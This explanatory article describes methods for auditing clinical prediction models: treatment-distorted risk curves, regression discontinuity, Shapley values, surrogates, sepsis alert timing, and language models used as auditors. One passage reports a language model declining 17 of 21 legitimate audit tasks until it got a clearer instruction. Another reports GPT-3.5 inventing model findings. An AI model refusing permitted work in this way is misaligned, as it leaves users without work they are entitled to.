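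*Doubly robust pointwise confidence intervals for a monotonic continuous treatment effect curve* (2025) similarly notes that, for treatments unlikely to do harm, an estimated effect curve that changes direction might be a sign of missing confounders.

### Findings in the pneumonia records

In the MedisGroups data, the risk of death rises quickly as blood urea nitrogen goes from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then levels off between 40 and 80. Lengerich and colleagues attribute the plateau to treatment that starts around 40. The pattern is sharper in men than in women, whose risk rises steadily from 30 to 50, and the researchers suggest that doctors followed the treatment threshold more strictly for men. The data do not record treatments, so the researchers could not check this.

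Their reading of the blood pressure curve is harder to accept. Risk rises abruptly when systolic pressure falls below 80 mmHg, which they take as a sign of a treatment protocol. But an effective treatment that started below 80 would lower the risk there. The rise fits their model only if patients below 80 got worse care or a harmful treatment. It could also occur without any treatment rule, if shock becomes much more deadly around that pressure.

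The way a database stores values can also distort risk curves. The raised stretch in the heart rate curve was caused by the database storing normal heart rates as zero, not by treatment. Chen and colleagues corrected it by lowering that stretch to the risk level of patients with a stored zero.

Neither test can detect the best-known pattern in these data, the lower risk of death among patients with asthma. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its curve has only two values and no shape in which to find a jump or a hump. Lengerich's group reports that the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease, and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. The estimates did not depend on the kind of model used. But the group recognised these effects as suspicious by comparing them with medical knowledge, as reviewers of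 any readable model have to do.

### Findings in three intensive care datasets

The researchers then applied the method to three versions of the Boston intensive care database: MIMIC-II (24,509 hospital stays), MIMIC-III (27,349) and MIMIC-IV (76,540). All three versions come from the same hospital and overlap in time, so a pattern that appears in each has not been independently confirmed three times.

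Some effects were weaker in the newer data than in the older. In MIMIC-II, risk rose sharply as blood urea nitrogen went from 20 to 35 mg/dL and then stayed level up to 100. By the 2010s, its effect on risk was small. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also smoothed out, but the jump at 80 remained, which would make sense if doctors treat patients less aggressively once they turn 80. Lengerich's group attributes the changes to better treatment protocols and to scores that combine several measurements. Changes in which patients the hospital admitted or tested could also have altered the curves in this way.

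In all three datasets, risk was low at sodium levels between 135 and 145 mEq/L, rose above 145, and then fell above 150. Patients above 155 had a lower estimated risk than patients at 145. In MIMIC-IV, which includes treatment data, patients with sodium above 150 were more likely to get water and electrolytes. The researchers concluded that doctors treat severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little.

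In MIMIC-IV, risk peaks at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 mg/dL and drops sharply at higher levels. This effect is stronger than in the older MIMIC-III data, so creatinine became more misleading over time. Use of continuous dialysis rises steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Lengerich's group infers that dialysis protects the patients with the worst kidney function, and that giving it to more patients with lower creatinine might save lives.

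In both cases, treatment and risk change at similar values, which is only an association. The match for creatinine is also incomplete, because the second increase in dialysis fits the falling risk but the first, at 3, comes where risk is reaching its peak.

### Sodium in other hospitals

If treatment causes the decline above 150, hospitals with similar practice should show it too. *Prognostic consequences of borderline dysnatremia* (Darmon, Diconne and colleagues, 2013) studied 11,125 patients in 13 French intensive care units and found that mortality instead rose above 150. Within 30 days, 32.1% of patients with sodium between 145 and 150 on admission had died, compared with 39.9% of those between 150 and 155 and 54.5% of those above 155. After adjustment for severity and other factors, the hazard ratios compared with normal sodium were 1.34, 1.51 and 2.64.

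Only 101 of the French patients were above 155. If the share in MIMIC-II is similar, about 220 stays were above that level, so the most surprising part of the Boston curve may also be based on few patients. The bootstrap interval should be wider there, and Lengerich's group acknowledges that sparse data can create false jumps.

A much larger American study, *Altered consciousness mediates the effect of hypernatremia, but not hyponatremia, on mortality* (Armengol de la Hoz, Hao and colleagues, 2023), falls between the two. It used the records of 195,568 intensive care patients from many hospitals. Compared with patients whose sodium was between 135 and 140, the adjusted odds of death were 1.89 times as high between 145 and 150 and 1.86 times as high from 150 upwards, so the odds levelled off without clearly falling.

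The same study suggests how a risk curve could fall without any treatment. High sodium is associated with reduced consciousness, which is associated with death. Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues split the effect of sodium into a part that runs through consciousness and a direct part. The total effect was 0.04 in both of the highest sodium groups, but the direct part was 0.04 between 145 and 150 and only 0.02 from 150 upwards. If a model also includes a consciousness score, as many intensive care models do, its sodium curve could therefore bend downwards because the consciousness curve accounts for part of the risk. An auditor can check for this by refitting the model without that score and seeing whether the hump disappears.

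### Other explanations for the creatinine hump

Creatinine is an imperfect measure of kidney function because it comes from muscle. A frail patient with failing kidneys may have a fairly low level, and excess fluid in the body lowers it further by dilution. Patients with moderately raised creatinine could therefore be sicker overall than those with very high creatinine, whatever their treatment.

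Chang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients*, tested something close to this. They studied 1,600 American intensive care patients who had dialysis for sudden kidney failure. Among those with creatinine below 4 mg/dL before dialysis, 44.9% died within 30 days, compared with 21.9% of those at 4 or above. After adjustment for other illnesses, vital signs, treatments and laboratory tests, the odds of death were still 77% higher in the low group. The result was consistent in 694 patients from MIMIC-III, one of the datasets Lengerich's group used. *Continuous renal replacement therapy outcomes in acute kidney injury* reports a similar pattern among patients who all had continuous dialysis. Creatinine above 3 at the start of treatment was associated with 44% lower odds of death.

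Since everyone in these studies had dialysis, having it or not cannot explain the difference. In Chang and colleagues' study, continuous dialysis was more common in the low-creatinine group (39.2% against 17.5%), which also had more patients on drugs to support blood pressure and more with fluid overload. But doctors who start dialysis at a low creatinine often have another urgent reason, so selection may make the low group unusually ill compared with all patients at that level. The studies make muscle mass and general illness credible explanations, but they do not rule out a benefit from dialysis.

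The far right of the curve may also include people on long-term dialysis, who often have high creatinine even when they come to intensive care for something else. *Outcomes of Chronic Hemodialysis Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*, a review, describes a database in which 34.5% of these patients died in hospital, against 61.6% of patients who needed dialysis for sudden kidney failure. In the cohort where everyone had continuous dialysis, the gap was smaller (54.3% against 60.7%) and could be due to chance. If long-term patients do produce the hump, it still partly reflects a treatment effect, because dialysis keeps them alive. But the hump would then give no reason to start dialysis earlier in patients with sudden kidney failure.

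Randomised trials have tested earlier dialysis directly. *A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy* uses data from a trial of 2,927 patients in 15 countries and estimates a difference in 90-day mortality of 0.13 percentage points between an early and a standard start (95% credible interval −3.30 to 3.40). *Accelerated versus standard initiation of renal replacement therapy for critically ill patients* pools ten trials with 4,753 patients and also found no overall effect on mortality. Mortality was lower with an early start in the subgroup on continuous dialysis, the type in question here, but subgroup results are weaker evidence than the overall result. These trials compare two starting times, so they do not show whether dialysis caused the hump, but they weaken the case for using the hump as a reason to extend dialysis to more patients.

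### When a jump is good evidence of a treatment effect

Economists and medical researchers use regression discontinuity to measure a treatment's effect at a threshold. They start from a known treatment rule, whereas an auditor using the jump test starts from a curve and has to guess the rule. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026) explains when researchers can interpret the jump causally. The central condition is that patients just above and just below the threshold are comparable except for their treatment.

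If doctors follow the rule strictly, the jump equals the treatment's effect for patients at the threshold. If they follow it loosely but treatment still rises suddenly there, researchers divide the jump in the outcome by the jump in treatment. Suppose the share of patients treated in the invented hospital jumps from 20% to 70% at 3.5, where the untreated risk is 25%. Observed risk drops from 22.5% to 16.25%. Dividing this 6.25-point drop by the 50-point rise in treatment gives 12.5 points, the true benefit at that creatinine level. The calculation needs treatment records and some further assumptions, and it does not work for a smooth hump, where treatment never changes suddenly.

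Cattaneo and Titiunik list checks that an auditor could run on any jump an EBM displays. Age and other characteristics that treatment cannot affect should not jump at the same point. The number of patients should not jump there either, since a pile-up on one side suggests that someone has influenced the measurement. The jump should persist when the auditor looks at reasonably wider or narrower ranges around the threshold, and similar jumps should not appear at values where no rule applies. Passing these checks does not prove that the treatment caused the jump, especially if some other part of care changes at the same value.

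The main example shows how much data this kind of analysis can require. It included 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for suspected clots in the lung, with a scan recommended above a certain result. The analysis tested whether the contrast dye used in the scan damages the kidneys. The best estimate of the effect on kidney function was close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval for patients whose scan depended on the threshold ran from a loss of 4.9 units to a gain of 4.0.

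The method can also give wrong results when treatment has altered the recorded measurement. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, analyses hospital alerts that go out when a repeatedly measured risk score crosses a threshold. If researchers compare patients by their highest score during the stay, that score may have been recorded after an earlier alert changed the patient's care. In one of Hait's examples, an alert that lowers the risk of death or another bad outcome by 4 percentage points appears to raise it by 1. An alert with no effect would appear to raise it by 5.

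In that example, the early alert raises later scores for half of the patients and lowers them for the others. These shifts cancel out in the number of patients on each side of the threshold, so counting patients does not reveal the error. Using each patient's first score removes the error, provided that early and late treatment work equally well, but collecting more data or narrowing the comparison does not. The MedisGroups records hold the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours, so their curves could have a similar problem. Where possible, auditors should fit the curves to the first value measured before treatment.

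### Treatments that leave no jump or hump

Passing both tests is weak evidence that a model is free of treatment effects. If doctors in the invented hospital treated half of the patients at every creatinine level, observed risk would rise in a straight line from 7.5% to 30%. The curve would look normal, but every prediction would be a quarter below the untreated risk.

A modest treatment under a loose rule can also go undetected. If the treatment cut risk by a tenth instead of a half, and the share treated again grew from 0% at 3 to 100% at 4, observed risk would rise from 20% to 27% over that range without falling.

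Even a powerful treatment leaves no jump or hump in the risk curve if doctors start it at exactly the best creatinine level. Suppose a treatment with serious side effects brings every patient's risk to 20%, whatever their creatinine. The best level to start it is 3.0, where untreated patients also have a 20% risk. Observed risk then rises to 20% at 3.0 and stays at 20% for higher levels. A model would predict the same risk for a patient at 5 as for one at 3, although the patient at 5 would have a 40% risk without treatment.

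Lengerich and colleagues expect risk curves to become smoother as doctors choose treatments more precisely, and they interpret the fading effect of blood urea nitrogen this way. If they are right, better care has removed the visible sign of treatment from the curve, but the model still predicts risk for patients who receive that care. An auditor who finds a flat curve for a dangerous condition should therefore ask how patients with that condition are treated, even if neither test flags the curve.

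## Auditing models that can only be queried or explained afterwards

An auditor can read risk curves only if the developers built a readable model and shared it. Many hospitals buy a risk model from a company that keeps the model's workings secret. The hospital may get an interface that returns a prediction for any patient it enters, or only a list of scores for its own patients. An auditor can still compute post hoc explanations, which are descriptions of a model's behaviour produced after training. These can show that asthma lowers a model's predicted risk, but not whether treatment or biology is the reason, since both can produce the same predictions.

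### Partial dependence

The simplest method is to change one feature and see what happens to the predictions. The auditor gives the feature the same value for every patient in a sample, leaves the other features as they are and averages the results. The partial dependence at value v is

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, zᵢ)

where f is the model, n is the number of patients and zᵢ stands for patient i's other features. Repeating this for several values gives a curve. If the closed model is a GAM and the auditor averages log-odds, the curve has the same shape as the model's own risk curve.

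The auditor scores every patient twice, once with asthma set to "yes" and once with it set to "no". In the invented hospital, a model that had learned only the pattern in the records would give an average risk of 7.2% with asthma and 11.2% without it. A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous could spot the problem.

An average can also hide the effect of asthma. Suppose doctors sent only asthma patients under 50 to intensive care, and the model learned to subtract 0.5 from the log-odds for asthma below that age and add 0.5 above it. If half of the sample is under 50, the average effect on the log-odds is zero. Drawing a separate line for each patient or age group would reveal the two opposite effects. Switching asthma to "yes" also creates rare combinations, such as asthma without asthma drugs, for which the model's predictions may be unreliable.

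### Shapley values for two features

Shapley values divide a single patient's prediction among the features. The method comes from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, give the formula for feature i:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

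Here p is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. With two features there are two possible orders, each with a weight of one half.

A patient in the invented hospital has asthma and wheezes. As before, 10% of all patients have asthma, 60% of patients with asthma wheeze, 10% of those without it wheeze, and wheezing has no effect of its own.

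| What is known about the patient | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% |
| Asthma | 7.2% |
| Wheezing | 9.6% |
| Asthma and wheezing | 7.2% |

Learning about asthma first lowers the prediction by 3.6 percentage points. Learning about it after wheezing lowers the prediction by 2.4 points, so the Shapley value for asthma is the average of the two changes, −3.0 points. Wheezing lowers the prediction by 1.2 points if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.6 points. The two values add up to −3.6 points, the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

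Wheezing gets some of the credit because patients who wheeze are more likely to have asthma. The calculation in the paper by Vo and colleagues requires training a separate model for every set of features, which an outside auditor cannot do with a vendor's model. Software for closed models often fills in the unknown features with values from other patients instead. If only wheezing were known, 10% of the filled-in patients would have asthma and the prediction would stay at 10.8%, so asthma would get the full −3.6 and wheezing would get 0. An auditor needs to know which calculation the software uses, because the retraining method could make wheezing look protective in a model that ignores it.

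Vo and colleagues found that the choice of method for filling in missing data changed the Shapley values, and that the method with the smallest prediction error did not always give the most accurate Shapley values.

Auditors often summarise Shapley values by averaging their absolute sizes over all patients, which removes the sign and makes a rare feature look unimportant. With the second calculation, asthma contributes −3.6 points for a tenth of the patients and +0.4 for the rest, so its average size is only 0.72. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide to evaluating explanations of medical AI, suggests looking for bias among features with disproportionately high importance, but this could easily miss asthma. A plot that shows each patient's signed value as a dot is safer.

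### Surrogate models and subgroup search

A surrogate is a readable model trained to reproduce the scores of a closed one. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) showed how to build one using only a dataset with features, scores and actual outcomes, without sending the closed model any new cases. They trained two GAMs of the same type on these data, a mimic model that predicts the scores and an outcome model that predicts the outcomes, and compared the two models' curves.

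The first tests of the method used scores whose workings were partly public. One was a simple rule that estimates whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon, using three features with weights of 3, 1 and 1. The mimic model recovered those weights and gave the remaining features zero. For a Chicago police score, the mimic model assigned importance to the eight features the police said they used and almost none to eight others.

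The method worked less well on COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The mimic model gave people aged 18 and 19 a low risk, while the outcome model gave the youngest people the highest risk. But every mimic model had a typical error of at least 2 points on the ten-point scale. Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used features they did not have, so they devised a test. If a missing feature influences both the scores and the outcomes, the two models should make large errors on the same people. The two models' errors were positively correlated for COMPAS (0.10 to 0.13) and had a correlation close to zero for the other scores.

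The comparison could give false reassurance about an asthma effect. If the vendor's training hospitals and the local hospital both treat asthma aggressively, the mimic and outcome models will both show asthma as protective, and their curves will match. The test for missing features would not identify intensive care either, because the vendor's model does not use it. The comparison works better where local care differs from care at the training hospitals. In the invented example, if only half of the local asthma patients go to intensive care, the local odds ratio is 1.7, while the vendor's scores imply 0.6.

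Subgroup search fits an additive model to the closed model's predictions, then looks for combinations of features, such as women over 80 with a certain symptom, whose predictions differ from the fit. The search would miss an effect of asthma alone, because the additive model would capture it with its own term for asthma. It could find the effect if the closed model applied it only to a combination, such as asthma in patients under 50. The auditor therefore also has to check whether each feature raises or lowers predicted risk.

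### Faults that nobody suspects

These methods are most valuable if they expose a fault the auditor was not looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether they do this for image models. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class as a false clue. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to use it when estimating bone age. They counted a model as faulty if adding the clue to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to the class that had the clue in training.

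Heat maps of influential pixels highlighted the tag in images that contained it. On images without the tag, the maps did not clearly show that anything was wrong. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. Some maps also highlighted the tag when the model was sound and did not rely on it.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend models that recognise dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people not warned about false clues, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more doubtful but not enough to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only those using a method that tests for a named concept rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

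Other researchers are more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares faulty and sound models and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown false correlations. However, a hospital with a single vendor model has no sound copy to compare it with. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that explanations helped users in two of three tasks, including detecting bias, but did not help them understand why a model failed.

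These studies all use images, and a risk model with 46 named features is easier to check. An auditor can test every feature on the list, including asthma, without suspecting it first. Intensive care is harder to check because it is not on the list. A similar problem arose in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), where a heat map could not reveal a planted patch because the misclassified test image did not contain it. Finding the patch required the training data, which vendors often withhold.

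Users may also fail to act on a fault that an explanation shows them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study in which biased models made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. The explanations showed that the models relied on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

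### Using Shapley values to clean up clinical notes

Developers with full access to a model can use explanations to change it. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, to predict next-day discharge from clinical notes. They studied 1,956 hospital stays for planned spine surgery, 438 of which ended the day after the operation. Even notes written on the day of surgery can contain phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow", so the model could predict discharge from the doctor's stated plan.

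In the audit, the team trained the model, then used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to its predictions. They selected words with large contributions that also appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms, including "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow". They blanked out these words in the training notes and trained the same kind of model again. They left the test notes unchanged.

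AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85. The model identified 57% of next-day discharges, down from 68%, but 66% of its discharge predictions were correct, up from 61%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, improved from 0.093 to 0.071. Cho and colleagues interpret these results as showing a more cautious and better calibrated model that relies less on discharge terms.

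The experiment does not establish that Shapley values were responsible for making the model more cautious, because the team did not try blanking out random words, which might have had the same effect. Only words on the prepared list could qualify, so the audit could not find a clue that nobody had thought of. The paper acknowledges that some of these words may also reflect sound clinical judgement about a patient's recovery.

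The choice of notes may have introduced another clue. The team kept only notes from the day of surgery for patients who left the next day, but for patients who stayed longer it excluded notes from the day before discharge onwards. If that rule let in notes from later days of a long stay, the model could identify these patients from descriptions of their second or third day in hospital, even if discharge terms were removed. The paper also describes its inputs as notes from the day of surgery, so it is unclear whether later notes were included.

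A user who cannot retrain the model can test whether it relies on a suspected phrase. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for auditing text classifiers, examines cases where a cue is present but the correct answer contradicts it. For a discharge model, these would be patients who stayed although their notes mention going home tomorrow. If the model predicts discharge for them more often than for patients without the phrase, it probably relies on the phrase.

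### Language models that read risk curves

Large language models can do some of the reading that tires human reviewers. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) introduced TalkToEBM, a program that converts each curve of an EBM into a text list of intervals and values. The full pneumonia model was too long for GPT-4 to read at once, so the program supplied one curve at a time and then prompted GPT-4 to summarize the most surprising patterns.

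GPT-4 flagged several patterns that human auditors would want to examine. Risk fell when creatinine rose above about 5, when sodium rose above 159, and at heart rates between 170 and 200. For creatinine, it suggested that there might be too few patients at high levels, or that very ill patients might receive more aggressive care. It also flagged impossible negative values for albumin, a blood protein. The paper's title mentions repairs, but the paper does not test any.

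Some of GPT-4's answers were wrong. It listed as surprising that risk fell as blood pressure rose, although very low pressure is a well-known danger sign in pneumonia. It also gave an 82-year-old a 57.2% risk of death, which Lengerich and colleagues accepted as correct. GPT-4 had converted only the age term, 0.29, into a probability and left out the model's baseline. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10.9%, the average in these data, adding 0.29 to the log-odds gives a risk of about 14%.

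*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) measured the basic skills. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rose or only fell, but also wrongly put 9 of 50 other curves in that category, most of which nearly qualified. GPT-3.5, an older model, read only 3 of the 75 values correctly.

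A language model might also recall a published finding instead of reading the curve. The pneumonia data have never been public, but several papers describe models trained on them, and the asthma rule is the most famous result. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 about surprises in a pneumonia model without giving it the model, it invented five, including lower mortality among smokers. GPT-4 replied that it had no model to interpret.

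Bordt and colleagues reversed curves to test whether GPT-4 was reading them or recalling its training data. In a model of survival on the Titanic, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 reported that being male improved the chance of survival and called this counterintuitive, so it had read the altered curve. The researchers describe their few examples as "far from conclusive".

Neither paper uses asthma as an example. Asthma would be a poor test without a similar control, because a language model that reports "asthma lowers risk" may have learned this from the 2015 paper. An auditor could reverse the asthma term and see whether the language model's answer changes. Replacing the name with "feature 17" would prevent recall, but the language model could then no longer use medical knowledge to identify the effect as suspicious.

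### From reading curves to running experiments

Newer language models can study a closed model by writing code that queries it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested this on small neural networks trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In one training set, they lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, as if families had taken dying patients home and nobody had recorded the deaths. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, found this group in all six runs in which it could run calculations. It had the network's weights in three of those runs and only the network's predictions in the other three, and its accuracy did not measurably differ. A vendor would therefore not have to reveal its model's weights for an audit like this one.

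When GPT-6 Astra had only a one-sentence instruction and no calculation tool, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks. It argued, among other things, that nobody can identify a distorted group without a reference for comparison. A more explicit instruction stopped the refusals, but Liu and Yang accept that the argument is mathematically correct. The same network could have come from accurate records of women farmers who really did survive more often. The successful audits found an unusual group, but calling its low risk an error required knowing how the deaths were recorded.

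### A blinded test on 32 stroke models

The same researchers, Liu and Yang (2026), then studied models trained on real patients in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 people in 36 countries in the 1990s. They trained four kinds of model (logistic regression, an EBM, boosted trees and a neural network) on 25 features recorded at enrolment, such as age, drowsiness and blood pressure. They trained one model of each kind to predict death within six months and another to predict death or dependency at six months. All eight models had an AUROC of about 0.79.

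The researchers made three copies of each of the eight clean models and planted one flaw in each copy, which gave 24 flawed models. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were flawed. It could send code to a calculator that returned predictions but revealed nothing else about the model. A typical audit took 16 minutes. A program applied judging rules that the researchers had fixed in advance.

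| Planted flaw | Example | Audits that found it | Models in which the script found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low in a subgroup | Women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | Drowsiness lowers the risk of death | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | Risk jumps when systolic pressure passes 159 | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

The subgroup flaws lowered the log-odds by 1, which turns a 20% risk into about 8%. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. Its three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. It missed one reversed factor, a problem with spatial vision, which had the smallest original effect of the eight factors reversed.

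Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary audit script, which found all 24 flaws. The script had an advantage because they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of ten established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself, but its prompt named the same three kinds of flaw, so the study does not show what it would find without being told them.

Each audit also produced a surrogate model, which reproduced on average 97.6% of the variation in the closed model's log-odds, compared with 95.9% for an additive surrogate fitted by an analyst. The audit surrogates typically had 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, so a doctor could not understand one at a glance.

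### Long lists of problems

The audits reported 1,132 problems, and the program could check 1,089 of them against the models. Of these, 655 (60%) failed the check, though most of the failed reports had some basis in the models. In 412 cases, the model had the reported feature, usually a small step in risk, but the feature's size was below the threshold of 0.25 on the log-odds scale. Another 79 reports were true for at least 5% of patients. The program could not find the problems described in the remaining 164, which make up 15% of all checkable reports. The researchers devised these three categories after seeing the results.

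Audits that found the planted flaw listed it first in 68 of 69 cases. But audits of clean models also reported problems, averaging 17 each compared with 10 for flawed models, and 21 of the 24 reported at least one. The first problem passed the check in only six of those 21 audits, and in 11 the program could not find it. A hospital does not know in advance whether its model is clean, so it should check every reported problem, including the first, with further queries.

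GPT-6 Astra also listed relationships it labeled unexpected. For the clean models, it listed 601 distinct relationships, and 68 of them (11%) also held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random feature pairs. A standard regression search produced a shorter list of its strongest candidates, and 28% of those held. When the researchers first removed relationships that failed a check on the training data, 33% of those from GPT-6 Astra and 30% of those from the regression search held.

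### The test that planted flaws do not provide

Liu and Yang added each flaw to the output of a finished model:

flawed log-odds = original log-odds + planted change

The flawed model's predictions therefore disagree with the patients' outcomes. If it predicts 8% mortality for a group in which 20% died, anyone with the outcomes can see the error. The asthma rule is a different kind of fault because it agrees with the outcomes.

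Checking relationships in later patients does not solve this, because the asthma rule would also pass if doctors kept treating patients the same way. The 68 relationships that held are more likely to be real patterns in the records, but some could still depend on how doctors treated stroke.

The reversed risk factors come closest to the asthma case. GPT-6 Astra recognised most of them from medical knowledge, for example that drowsiness is a bad sign after a stroke. It would probably also flag asthma if a model showed it as protective. There is little evidence on how well it does this for less familiar features. The program could not check 43 reports of a wrong direction because they concerned factors outside the list of ten. A treatment that weakens a real risk without reversing it would not match any of the three kinds of flaw.

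A more relevant test would put the treatment effect into the patients' outcomes before training. In half the datasets, a feature would be dangerous but lead to excellent treatment, and in the other half it would truly protect patients. The resulting models could be identical, as in the invented asthma example, so no sequence of queries could tell them apart. The test would measure whether the auditor uses medical knowledge well and asks for treatment records before reaching a conclusion.

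### When a vendor supplies only predictions

A hospital should first ask the vendor for a test account that scores invented patients. The auditor then takes several hundred real records with the names removed, changes one feature at a time, and checks whether the predicted risk moves in the direction doctors wrote down in advance, as in an audit of a readable model. Repeating this by age group and for common combinations of illnesses should catch effects that cancel out on average. A language model can suggest more combinations, as long as a program checks each claim against the vendor's model.

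If the vendor refuses, the hospital can train a mimic model on the vendor's scores for its own patients. Before interpreting the mimic model's curves, it should measure how closely the mimic model reproduces those scores. If the errors are as large as they were for COMPAS, the hospital may learn little about the vendor's model from the curves.

The hospital usually has its own treatment records, which show what queries cannot. For each feature that looks too protective, the auditor can use these records to compare how often and how soon patients with and without it received intensive care or other effective treatments. Suppose asthma patients get low risk scores and 95% of them went to intensive care. The hospital would then have almost no evidence that such patients are safe without that care. This does not prove that the care explains the scores, especially if the vendor trained the model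 elsewhere.

The vendor should also answer questions about the training data. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask about an AI tool, including whether the developers studied similar patients, how they defined the outcome and who is accountable when the tool fails. None directly covers how doctors treated the patients in the training data, so a hospital should ask that too, along with which treatments the model takes into account.

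A hospital cannot edit a closed model, but it can restrict how staff use the scores. It could require a doctor to assess every pneumonia patient with asthma without the score, or refuse to use the model for admission decisions until the vendor explains the effect.

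## Checking whether a model predicts illness or the clinician's response to it

The pneumonia models had no data on how doctors treated their patients. Many newer hospital models include test orders and drugs as features, which can cause a different problem. A doctor who suspects a serious infection orders blood cultures, which test for microbes in the blood, and starts antibiotics. A model that uses those entries can then give the patient a high score, which will often be right but add nothing to what the doctor already suspected.

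Most of the evidence concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals want a warning before staff notice it. The most studied model comes from Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to a large share of US hospitals. Epic keeps the model's workings private, but a hospital can still see when a patient's score rises.

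### Suspicion in the features and in the outcome

Clinicians' actions carry a lot of information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays. The study's models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models came close to the published performance of models that used the full record.

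The timeline check for dataset gaps misses this problem because a culture order already exists when the model makes its prediction. But a patient whom nobody is worried about yet won't have a culture order.

The outcome can depend on clinicians too. Researchers often use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Medical records don't directly record suspicion, so researchers infer it from treatment. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, required a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order.

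Under this definition, a patient with sepsis whom nobody tests or treats counts as not having sepsis. If the model flags that patient, the evaluation counts the flag as a false alarm, even though a warning would help most in this case. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the definition requires, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct.

Sepsis-3 may also date the illness too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Eight cases is a small sample, and clinicians reading a case description in a survey may be more alert to sepsis than staff on a busy ward. Still, a model that predicts Sepsis-3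 three hours ahead could raise its alert after a careful doctor would have recommended antibiotics.

### A time-stamped audit

To find out whether a model is ahead of the staff, an auditor can compare the time of each score with the time of each order:

1. Save every score with the time at which the model produced it, preferably while the model runs silently, so that its alerts cannot influence the orders.
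2. Fix the definition of the illness and the time at which each patient first meets it.
3. Find the first sign that a clinician suspected the illness. For sepsis, this could be an order for antibiotics, cultures, intravenous fluids or lactate, a blood test that doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is.
4. Drop all scores from that moment on.
5. Recompute the AUROC and the lead time, which is the interval between the first alert and the event. Then repeat the analysis with each kind of order on its own.

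The table shows an invented patient in a hospital where a score of 6 triggers an alert.

| Time | Event | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | | 4 |
| 11:00 | Doctor orders lactate | |
| 12:00 | | 9 |
| 13:00 | Doctor orders cultures and antibiotics | |
| 14:00 | | 20 |
| 15:00 | Patient meets the sepsis definition | |
| 18:00 | | 45 |

The alert comes at 12:00, three hours before the patient meets the definition but an hour after the doctor ordered lactate. The patient's highest score is 45 over the whole stay, 20 before the patient meets the definition, 9 before the culture order, and 4 before any order. The auditor can use only the score of 4 to see how the model rated this patient before the doctor acted.

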